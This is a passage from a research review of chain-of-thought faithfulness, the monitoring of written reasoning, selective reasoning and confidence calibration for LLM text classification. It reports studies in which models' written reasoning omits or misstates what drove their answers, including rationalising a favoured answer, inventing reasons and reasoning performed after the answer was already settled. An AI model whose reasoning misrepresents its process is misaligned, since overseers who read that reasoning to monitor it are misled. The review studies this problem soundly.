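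The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, which could account for all the unfaithful pairs of a model with a rate of 0.37%. Claude's rate of 0.04% is low partly because, with the 1,024-token budget, the model failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, but the model sometimes invented a reason to answer, so its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly.

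The cause is also uncertain. Different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its written reasoning could accurately show what drove the answer, even if those facts are wrong. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film. In a further 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which faulty recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's internal activations partly reveal the lean before reasoning begins. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the model rationalises an answer it already favours.

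*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) looks for causes of model behaviour that nobody knows in advance. Its automated system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations, and flags surprising behaviour. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

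When Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled the model, and after the investigator changed them to `a` and `b`, the error occurred once in 30 responses. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the words "hooked on being accepted". When the request said "love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. A single word could affect a sentiment label in the same way.

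The study does not report how often models leave such causes out of their reasoning, and its main experiments ran with built-in reasoning switched off. Karvonen and colleagues say that in reasoning models the system found many behaviours whose cause is hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, including cases of unfaithful reasoning. They also warn against generalising from planted cues, citing a training method that improved predictions of a model's behaviour by 35 points in tests with planted cues but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

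### What an omission means

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought counts as an explanation only if someone has verified it by other means. One reason they give is that a model processes information along many paths at once but writes one sentence after another, so the text can describe only some of those paths. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a stored table of approximate sums. When asked for its method, the model described carrying digits as people learn to do at school.

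They are also concerned about misplaced trust. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought rely on it as an account of the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. GPT-4o did the initial sorting, so the estimate depends partly on how accurately it classified the papers. They still recommend that people continue to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring.

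Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the planted-cue test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short text must leave out most of what happened inside the model, and an omitted cue doesn't make the remaining steps false. On multi-step questions, many of the chains that the cue test had flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. Barez and colleagues reply that even a modest amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. The two positions are compatible, since a chain with no false steps can still omit a fact the user needed.

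METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) in August 2025, a month after the first version of *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) appeared. METR's paper tests the more practical question of whether someone who reads the chain can tell that a model used a clue, even without an explicit acknowledgement.

METR replaced multiple-choice questions with math problems that the models could not solve on their own and whose answers they could hardly guess, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were trivial, like a professor's opinion, while others required a calculation. METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. A chain of thought counted as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or wrote out every major step of working it out.

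METR examined 21,272 reasoning chains involving clues too complex to use without written reasoning, and found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. A detector built on OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem and the chain but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did about as well on trivial clues. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

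Even a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. If one chain in 100 relied on a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 1 chain in every 100 and wrongly flag 3.8, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct.

METR's reassuring results probably carry over poorly to classification. A note that an earlier annotator chose "sarcastic" is a trivial clue, which the model can follow without writing out any steps. METR's detector also had evidence that a reader of sarcasm labels lacks. If a model gets a very hard problem right without writing out the mathematics, the detector can tell from the missing work that the model used the clue. But a model can write two competent sentences about train delays and platform benches whether or not the annotator's note decided the label.

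## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

On easy questions, the answer often doesn't depend on the written reasoning. When experimenters cut the reasoning short or put an error into it, models mostly keep their answers on tasks that are easy for them and change them more often on tasks near the limit of their ability. Researchers can sometimes read the answer to an easy question from a model's internal state before it has written any reasoning. Answers that depend on the written reasoning aren't reliably more accurate, so persuasive reasoning is weak evidence that a label is right. Hardly any of these experiments used text classification.

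### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Another kind of faithfulness test changes the reasoning instead of the prompt and checks whether the answer changes with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four versions. Suppose a model writes three sentences about the post on the late train: nobody welcomes a delay, the writer praises it anyway, so the praise is insincere. An experimenter can

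- stop the model after the first sentence, or before it, and ask for the label at once;
- replace a sentence with a mistake, such as a claim that the writer enjoys waiting, and let the model carry on from there;
- reword the beginning of the chain and let the model carry on;
- replace the whole chain with a row of dots.

If the label stays the same after the first two changes, the model probably didn't need that reasoning to reach it. Rewording tests whether the exact phrasing carries information that a reader can't see. The dots test whether the model only needs extra computation.

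Lanham and colleagues tested an ordinary assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The prompted chains of reasoning averaged four sentences. Replacing the chains with dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording them barely changed it, so any benefit seems to have come from their content.

The answer depended on the chain far more on some tasks than on others. In the table, a dependence score of 0 means that the answer never changed. (The score is the area above a curve that plots how often the answer stays the same against how much of the original chain remains.)

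| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Dependence: chain cut short | Dependence: mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

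The written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC science sets.

How much the model's answers depended on the written reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it made the model less accurate.

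Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, dependence also fell as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues describe the reasoning of more capable models as less faithful, but the tests measure only dependence. A model that already has the answer could still describe accurately how it got there, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's internal process.

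### Continuing from an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a larger version of the mistake test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If a problem says that someone with five apples buys three more, the altered step might say seven more, for a total of 12. The model can then reach the correct total of eight without mentioning the mistake (which Jia and Mu call silent bypass), point out the mistake and correct it (self-correction), or conclude that there are 12 apples (error propagation).

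On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), they used five kinds of textual error, such as confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. They placed the errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets.

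| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

In the two ordinary models, errors had more effect on datasets where accuracy was lower. The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all have the same format and kinds of error. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it was 93% accurate, and 53.7% in global facts.

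The comparison between datasets is weaker, because the arithmetic errors appeared only on GSM8K. Jia and Mu therefore added the missing combinations for Gemma. Textual errors on GSM8K led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time. On a hard arithmetic task from BBH, the rate was 18.6% for textual errors and 64.5% for numerical ones. In their statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. The 0.8% figure understates the effect of error type on hard arithmetic, where the rate was about 46 percentage points higher for numerical errors.

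The BBH rate is also probably too high. On a random sample, two human annotators found error propagation in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% in the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the trend remains but is less steep.

A model near the limit of its ability might go wrong after any disturbance to its reasoning, whatever the inserted step claims. Jia and Mu found some evidence against this, as words from the inserted error reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong. Inserting a harmless rewording at the same point would be a stronger control.

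Jia and Mu call reasoning "decorative" when errors in it have little effect. That word is too strong for GSM8K, since some of the largest gains from chain-of-thought prompting are on mathematics. The model writes new steps after the error, and its answer may depend on those. A model that recovers from one bad step didn't need that step, but it may still need to reason.

The DeepSeek model, which has built-in reasoning, rarely followed errors in the reasoning on any dataset. Jia and Mu suggest that its training strengthened its tendency to check its reasoning. Its figures are hard to compare with the other models' because it is small and they kept only its longer chains.

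Errors placed early in the reasoning led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for late errors. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a related finding by Zhao and colleagues that steps lose their influence on the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through a chain.

### Answers that are readable early

If the later steps of a chain don't affect the answer, the model may have settled on it well before the chain ends. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points along each chain, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's internal activations, forced the model to choose an option immediately, and used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect from only the text so far whether the model had committed to an option.

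On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor did so only later. In 215 of 522 chains from R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

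On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so even on hard questions its written reasoning lagged behind its internal state.

Some researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but its text doesn't show it. Some delay is normal when an argument puts the evidence before the conclusion, because a monitor reading the text can't identify the answer until the text points to an option. Forcing the model to answer partway through gives stronger evidence, since it shows that the model would often have given the same answer without the rest of the chain.

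The probe's early confidence can still be wrong. On a question about Python, its confidence in one option rose to 90% while the model's reasoning applied the rules of Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning turned to Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

Signs of hesitation in the text (reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking) made up 4.5% of the steps in R1's less confident MMLU chains and 2.0% in the chains that were confident throughout. Within a single chain, however, they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence.

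### What this implies for easy labels

Neither study tested topic or sentiment classification, but accuracy alone sets a limit on how many labels reasoning can change. Suppose a model has accuracy $a_0$ with direct answering and $a_1$ after a chain of thought. If both labels for a text are right, they are the same label. The two labels can therefore differ only when at least one is wrong:

$$P(\hat{Y}_0 \neq \hat{Y}_1) \leq (1 - a_0) + (1 - a_1)$$

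With accuracies of 95% and 94%, the labels differ on at most 11% of texts. On the film reviews in *TextReasoningBench*, reasoning barely changed the already high scores, so by the same calculation it changed at most about a tenth to a fifth of the labels, depending on the model. The model would have given the other reviews the same label without reasoning. These scores are macro-F1, which is close to accuracy here because the classes are nearly balanced.

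On sarcasm, some models' labels did depend on the prompt for reasoning. After a chain of thought, Llama-3.1-8B got about 90 more sarcastic tweets right but 400 more ordinary ones wrong, so its label must have changed on at least 490 of the 1,400 tweets, or 35%.

A single wrong step may matter less. The task closest to classification in Jia and Mu's study is snarks, a BBH task that asks which of two statements is sarcastic. On snarks, Gemma followed the inserted error in 16.2% of cases, the lowest rate of any BBH task.

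For an easy label, the rationale often supports a choice the model would have made without it. The rationale may still give the right reasons, but asking the model to reason first doesn't guarantee that the reasoning determined the label.

### How training can produce reasoning that the answer skips

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models from scratch on one kind of sum, so that they could control everything the models learned from. Each training example had a problem, one step of working and an answer:

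$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96$$

The answer is 96 because the arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers then replaced a number with a random one in some of the problems and in some of the working. They always kept the correct answer to the original problem.

Suppose 1% of the problems and 10% of the working steps contain a random number. A model that calculates the answer from the working will be wrong on about 10% of the training examples, while one that calculates it directly from the problem will be wrong on about 1%. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favours calculating the answer directly from the problem, even though the model must still learn to write the working.

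With these error rates, the models went through three stages after learning the format. First, they calculated the answer from the working, which takes only one operation. Later, when the problem and the working disagreed, they spread their guesses over nearly all the possible answers, so their average uncertainty rose. Finally, they calculated the answer from the problem without using the working they had just written, and the answer stayed the same if the researchers changed that working.

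The models kept using the written reasoning as long as its error rate stayed below a threshold. The threshold was higher for more complicated problems, because skipping the reasoning was harder to learn. This fits the results from large models, whose answers depend less on the reasoning when the question is easy.

Wang and colleagues also report more skipping when the answer is easy to guess from one number in the problem. This contradicts the values in their text, where a measure they define as increasing with skipping is lower on such problems.

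A classifier could learn the same habit if its training data pair careful labels with careless rationales, since the text being classified would then predict the label better than the rationale does. This extrapolates from experiments on three-layer models doing arithmetic, which did not include reinforcement learning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy.

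### Does unfaithful reasoning warn of a wrong label?

If unfaithful reasoning tended to come with wrong answers, it could help find doubtful labels. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) tested for this link in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, using five ordinary models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts.

They first had a language model identify the smallest set of steps from which the answer follows. They then measured how much the probability of the answer depended on those steps, and how much it depended on the rest of the chain. Call the first amount $D_2$ and the second $D_1$. The unfaithfulness of the answer is

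$$\text{Unfaith}_Y = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

In the late-train example, the label "sarcastic" follows from two steps: nobody welcomes a delay, and the writer praises it. If the reasoning also includes a remark about the weather, and that remark changes the probability of "sarcastic", the change counts towards $D_1$.

To check the measure, they gave a model its own earlier answer, said that an expert had approved it, and told the model not to mention this. On one mathematics set, the measured unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, as it should if the measure works.

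Less faithful answers also tended to be more uncertain. The rank correlation between unfaithfulness and the spread of the model's answer probabilities was positive for every model and dataset, ranging from 0.33 to 0.80. Part of this correlation may come from how unfaithfulness is measured. When a model gives an answer a probability close to 1 whichever steps it sees, the other steps can barely change that probability, so unfaithfulness and spread will both be small.

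Faithfulness was not consistently linked to correctness. For the largest model, the published effect sizes convert to AUROCs of 0.44 on both mathematics datasets, where wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones, and 0.63 on the third dataset.

The two results are consistent if uncertainty is a weak sign of error here. Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty after the chain of thought, when token probability mostly reflects how well the answer fits the preceding text. Jia and Mu's experiment also shows why faithful reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, since a model that relies on its written steps will follow a bad step.

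The measure would be hard to use when the text alone is enough to determine the label. No step in the chain then has much effect on the label, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both close to zero and their ratio means little.

### Do the reasons justify the confidence?

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, compared a model's confidence with the strength of the reasons it gives. The confidence $C$ is the token probability of the chosen option after the reasoning. A second language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the reasoning supports that option, without seeing the correct answer. With $Q$ for this score, the alignment error over $N$ answers is

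$$E_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |C_i - Q_i|$$

Reasoning can fail this test even when the answer is right. In one example, a model correctly chose "swallow" with near-certainty but wrote in its rationale that bats lay eggs.

Xiong and colleagues trained three open models with rewards for correct answers, well-supported answers and confidence that matched the support. They tested each model on 500 questions from each of three datasets, which covered mathematics, medicine and school science. Alignment error fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. ECE fell in seven, and training on correctness alone gave better calibration on the medical questions for two of the three models.

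The largest drop in alignment error was for Gemma-2-9B on the medical questions:

| Gemma-2-9B, medical questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Average support score (%) | 81.5 | 94.5 |
| Alignment error (%) | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| ECE (%) | 46.9 | 42.2 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE, or about 99% before training and 98% after. Alignment therefore improved mainly because the rationales became more convincing. The model was still wrong on 44% of the questions.

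The same figures show how convincing the wrong answers were. Even if every right answer had a perfect support score, the wrong ones must have averaged at least

$$\frac{0.815 - 0.518}{1 - 0.518} = 0.62$$

before training. The same calculation gives at least 0.88 after training. For another model, Ministral 3 8B, it gives 0.85 before any training. These scores come from a language model rather than from people, but that judge had relevant background knowledge, which a typical reader may lack.

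### What a persuasive rationale adds

A rationale is evidence for a label only to the extent that right labels come with persuasive rationales more often than wrong ones do. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and its rationale is persuasive for 95% of the right labels and 85% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but the second is plausible given the support scores above. After reading a persuasive rationale, the chance that the label is right is

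$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.85} = 0.82$$

The reader gained two percentage points. Xiong and colleagues also tried to predict correctness from surface features of the rationale's language. Before training, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.61 on medicine and science, and between 0.67 and 0.82 on mathematics, where mistakes may be more visible in the text.

Readers also cannot easily tell which reasoning steps affected the answer. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) used further training to remove individual steps from a model's parameters and see which ones its answer relied on. People did not find the most influential steps plausible.

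A rationale is more useful as an argument to check than as a report of how the model chose the label. If the rationale is that the writer praises a delay, a reader can check whether the post contains that praise and whether it meets the definition of sarcasm. A misquotation, or an argument that supports a different label, is a good reason to recheck the label. Testing whether the label depended on the argument requires running the model again with the argument removed or changed.

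## How can one decide when to use reasoning and which confidence to trust?

One option is to have the model answer directly first, then use reasoning only on items where its confidence is low. On general question sets, two mid-sized models skipped reasoning on 26% to 32% of questions and stayed within about a point of their accuracy with reasoning on every question. A smaller model avoided much less reasoning. No confidence measure worked for every model or task, so choosing one requires a labelled sample from the task. About 2,000 labelled items are enough to detect a two-point gain in accuracy if reasoning changes whether the label is right on about a tenth of them. Training can make confidence more accurate, though the evidence on classification comes from small models.

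### Reasoning only on doubtful items

If a model would give most texts the same label with or without reasoning, writing a chain of thought for every text is mostly wasted effort. Selective reasoning starts with direct answering instead. With $s(x)$ for the confidence in the direct label of text $x$ and $\tau$ for a chosen threshold, the final label is

$$\hat{Y}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the direct label} & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau \\ \text{the label after reasoning} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

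Suppose a direct label takes 100 tokens and reasoning adds 1,000. For 10,000 texts, reasoning on everything takes 10,000 × 1,100 = 11 million tokens. Reasoning on only the least confident quarter takes

$$10{,}000 \times 100 + 2{,}500 \times 1{,}000 = 3.5 \text{ million}$$

If the model has to reread the doubtful texts for the second run, that adds 250,000 tokens. Doubtful texts may also need longer reasoning chains. At 1,500 tokens each, the total would be 4.75 million tokens, still less than half of what reasoning on every text would use.

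### Four ways to find the doubtful items

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, whose built-in reasoning the user can control. They used about 10,000 questions from seven sets, covering everyday knowledge, school subjects, mathematics, science and logic. None of the sets was a text-labelling task. They compared four measures of confidence in the direct answer:

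- **Perplexity:** This is low when the model gave each token of its answer a high probability. For a label of one token it equals $1/p$, so it ranks texts exactly as token probability does.
- **Margin:** This is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.
- **P(True):** A second call shows the model its own answer, and the score is the probability that it calls the answer true.
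- **Verbalised confidence:** The model states a number from 0 to 1 after its answer.

To set the threshold, they took a random tenth of the questions and looked for the setting that used the fewest tokens while keeping accuracy within one point of full reasoning. They then applied it to the rest, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The table shows the best measure for each model. The last column gives the accuracy expected from reasoning on the same number of questions chosen at random, calculated from the accuracies with and without reasoning.

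| Model and measure | Direct (%) | Reasoning on all (%) | Selective (%) | Share with reasoning (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 54.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 67.8 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 57.8 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 90.8 | 77.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 65 tokens per question, about 13% of what it would have saved by answering everything directly. This is probably because models already produce the shortest reasoning chains on questions they answer with high confidence.

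The best confidence measure for one model could be useless for another. Margin saved no reasoning on either Qwen model, and P(True) saved very little on GPT-OSS-20B. Verbalised confidence failed on all three models, which still reasoned on at least 98.9% of questions. The savings also depended on the question set. On GSM8K, direct answers were so often wrong that little reasoning could be skipped, and on the hard science questions of GPQA, confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B still reasoned on 50.8% of all questions when its direct answer was already right.

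Some of the success may come from pooling the seven sets, because a single threshold can save tokens just by separating everyday questions from mathematics. That would not help someone with only one labelling task. However, the two larger models also saved 30% to 50% of tokens on some individual sets without losing accuracy. These savings are somewhat optimistic, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues read them off curves for the same questions they were scoring.

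They also calculated that GPT-OSS-20B would reach 85.0% accuracy with a perfect gate, which uses reasoning only when the direct answer is wrong, compared with 79.9% when it reasons on every question. The gap comes from the roughly 5% of questions where the direct answer was right and the reasoned one was wrong.

Using reasoning only for items the model is unsure about works only if reasoning improves their labels, which it doesn't always do in classification. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, became worse at labelling sarcasm when it reasoned. If the direct labels are wrong because of a label bias, correcting the bias first takes less compute.

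The method also produces both direct and reasoned labels, and their token probabilities are not comparable. A direct label at 0.8 may be more reliable than a reasoned one at 0.99. Anyone planning to send uncertain labels to a human reviewer should set a separate threshold for each group, and could use sample agreement as the confidence measure for the reasoned labels. Averaging the direct and reasoned scores is another option, but it requires reasoning on every text.

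### A commercial model that returns label probabilities

Some models supply a confidence score with every label. One is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026 and calls a decision model. Jev takes a question with a fixed list of labels and returns a label, a probability for every label and a confidence score, without writing any text. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared Jev with 19 language models on 18 classification tasks, such as stance, humour, politeness and political ideology. The tasks had 7,977 items in total, with at most 500 per task. Three tasks served as a pilot, so the main results cover the other 15.

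Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, with a median deficit of 11.6 macro-F1 points. This comparison favors the language models, because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best one for each task using the same test items. The best language model cost a median of 44 times as much as Jev.

Jev's median ECE was 0.157, lower than the ECE of verbalised confidence for 16 of the 19 language models. The other three, all Claude models, did better, and Opus 5 had the lowest ECE at 0.066. This suggests that verbalised confidence is not always worse than a probability. The ranking may not be stable, because several inexpensive language models overtook Jev in calibration when Ibrahim and Zaki fitted a single temperature on the three pilot tasks.

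The study also reports Brier scores, but those for Jev and the language models don't seem comparable. A squared difference between a confidence and a 0-or-1 outcome cannot exceed 1, yet Jev's score on one task is 1.16, so its score is probably the sum of the squared errors over all labels.

To see whether high confidence was enough to accept a label, Ibrahim and Zaki looked at items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9. On the median task, these were 37.6% of the items, and Jev labelled 81.5% of them correctly, short of the 85% target set in advance. The median hides large differences:

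| Task | Accuracy, all items (%) | Accuracy at confidence of 0.9 or more (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 86.4 | 97.5 | 0.039 |
| Indian English dialect features | 71.1 | 92.2 | 0.063 |
| Power relations between Wikipedia editors | 61.0 | 64.4 | 0.233 |
| Empathy in peer-support conversations | 37.1 | 38.3 | 0.538 |

On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, but it was barely more accurate on those items than on the rest. Its overall accuracy was only slightly better than guessing among the three labels. The language models were also poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.48 and 0.64. In an earlier study, a small RoBERTa model trained on labelled examples reached a macro-F1 of 71.6, so the labels are not just noise. The annotators probably followed conventions that the prompt doesn't convey.

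The dialect result shows how hard it is to predict where a model's confidence will be unreliable. Jev had the lowest ECE of the 22 models in the main comparison, although Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to be unusually badly calibrated on this task.

They also tested routing, which keeps Jev's label when Jev is confident and sends the remaining items to a language model. This is selective reasoning with a second model in place of a chain of thought. With a threshold of 0.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, routing had a median accuracy of 67.4% at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which scored 67.8%. With a threshold of 0.5 and Gemma 4 31B, routing scored higher than Gemma alone (63.8% against 62.6%) because the two models made different mistakes. These thresholds look best on the same tasks used to measure accuracy, so part of that small gain may be luck.

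### Training the probability of the label

Training can target calibration directly. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) first examines why ordinary reinforcement learning leaves reasoning models overconfident. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on everyday-knowledge questions and content moderation.

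When 64 chains of thought were sampled per question, at least 94.6% ended with a token probability above 0.99, whether the label was right or wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the better outputs a model already produces, so it would have hardly any moderately confident chains to strengthen here.

They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that had led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. This agrees with what Welch and colleagues found by hiding the answer in the reasoning, and extends that finding to content moderation.

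Their remedy combines two training losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$$

The first loss, which applies to the reasoning, comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The second applies only to the label's token. Its training target is a probability of 1 for the label if it is right, and equal probabilities for all the labels if it is wrong. Yaldiz and colleagues don't push a wrong label's probability any lower, because the model might then print a label that contradicts its reasoning.

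The table shows results for the 8B model after training on 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. The model did not train on XSTest. ECE is in percentage points.

| Training | OpenAI: accuracy (%) | OpenAI: ECE | XSTest: accuracy (%) | XSTest: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 17.3 | 83.6 | 15.5 |
| Supervised, direct labels | 88.1 | 3.9 | 86.8 | 6.8 |
| GRPO | 88.8 | 10.7 | 86.2 | 13.5 |
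| GRPO with the label loss | 88.5 | 7.1 | 88.7 | 6.4 |

The label loss lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 3.0 to 8.4 points compared with GRPO alone (up to 9 according to the abstract). Accuracy usually changed little, though it fell by 2.7 points in one case. Supervised training on direct labels still gave lower ECE than GRPO with the label loss in nine of the 12 combinations. It also needs no reasoning when in use, and its accuracy with the 8B model on OpenAI's moderation data was within half a point of the other method's, so it is a sensible first choice for a moderation filter.

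The design of the loss may explain part of the remaining overconfidence. Suppose that chains of a certain kind lead to the right label with probability $a$, and that there are $K$ labels. The loss is lowest when the label's probability equals its average target:

$$a \times 1 + (1 - a) \times \frac{1}{K} = a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

With two labels and $a = 0.8$, this is 0.9, so even a perfectly trained model would be overconfident. At the 8B model's accuracy of 88.5%, the average excess would be 5.8 points, not far below the reported ECE of 7.1. Replacing each probability $p$ with $2p - 1$ would undo this bias in the two-label case, turning 0.9 back into 0.8.

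### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) instead train verbalised confidence, which the model states both before and after reasoning. Beforehand, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve this kind of problem, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has reached. The researchers therefore use a different training target for each figure.

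During training, the model answers each question several times. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar{c}$ be the share of right answers to that question. The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = 1 + c + \left[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \bar{c})^2\right] + \left[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2\right]$$

where the initial 1 is for the format. Suppose six of eight answers are right. The target for confidence before reasoning is then 0.75 in all eight cases. The target for confidence after reasoning is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A wrong answer with a final confidence of 0.9 earns 0.19 from the last term, while one with a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.96. On average, the model earns most from the squared terms by stating its true chance of being right, so this reward has no built-in overconfidence.

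Finlay and colleagues trained a 7B and a 30B model on mathematics problems. They had to train the first confidence figure alone for a while, because otherwise it converged to a few values. The table compares the 7B model, using its final confidence, with models trained by simpler schemes.

| Training of the 7B model | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC |
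|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.317 | 0.674 |
| Confidence after the answer, target $c$ | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.149 | 0.601 | 0.161 | 0.814 |
| Confidence after the answer, average of $c$ and $\bar{c}$ | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.127 | 0.599 | 0.141 | 0.789 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.082 | 0.809 |

CALIBER reduced ECE on all three sets. Its accuracy on mathematics was 78.0%, compared with 78.9% for the model rewarded only for right answers. On GPQA and TriviaQA, it was no better than the simplest confidence training at separating right answers from wrong ones. The mathematics results are slightly optimistic for every method, because Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to report and to test it.

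Swapping the two targets slightly lowered the 7B model's ECE on mathematics, to 0.024. But on question sets the models had not trained on, both were better calibrated with the original arrangement, which supports matching each target to what the model knows at that point.

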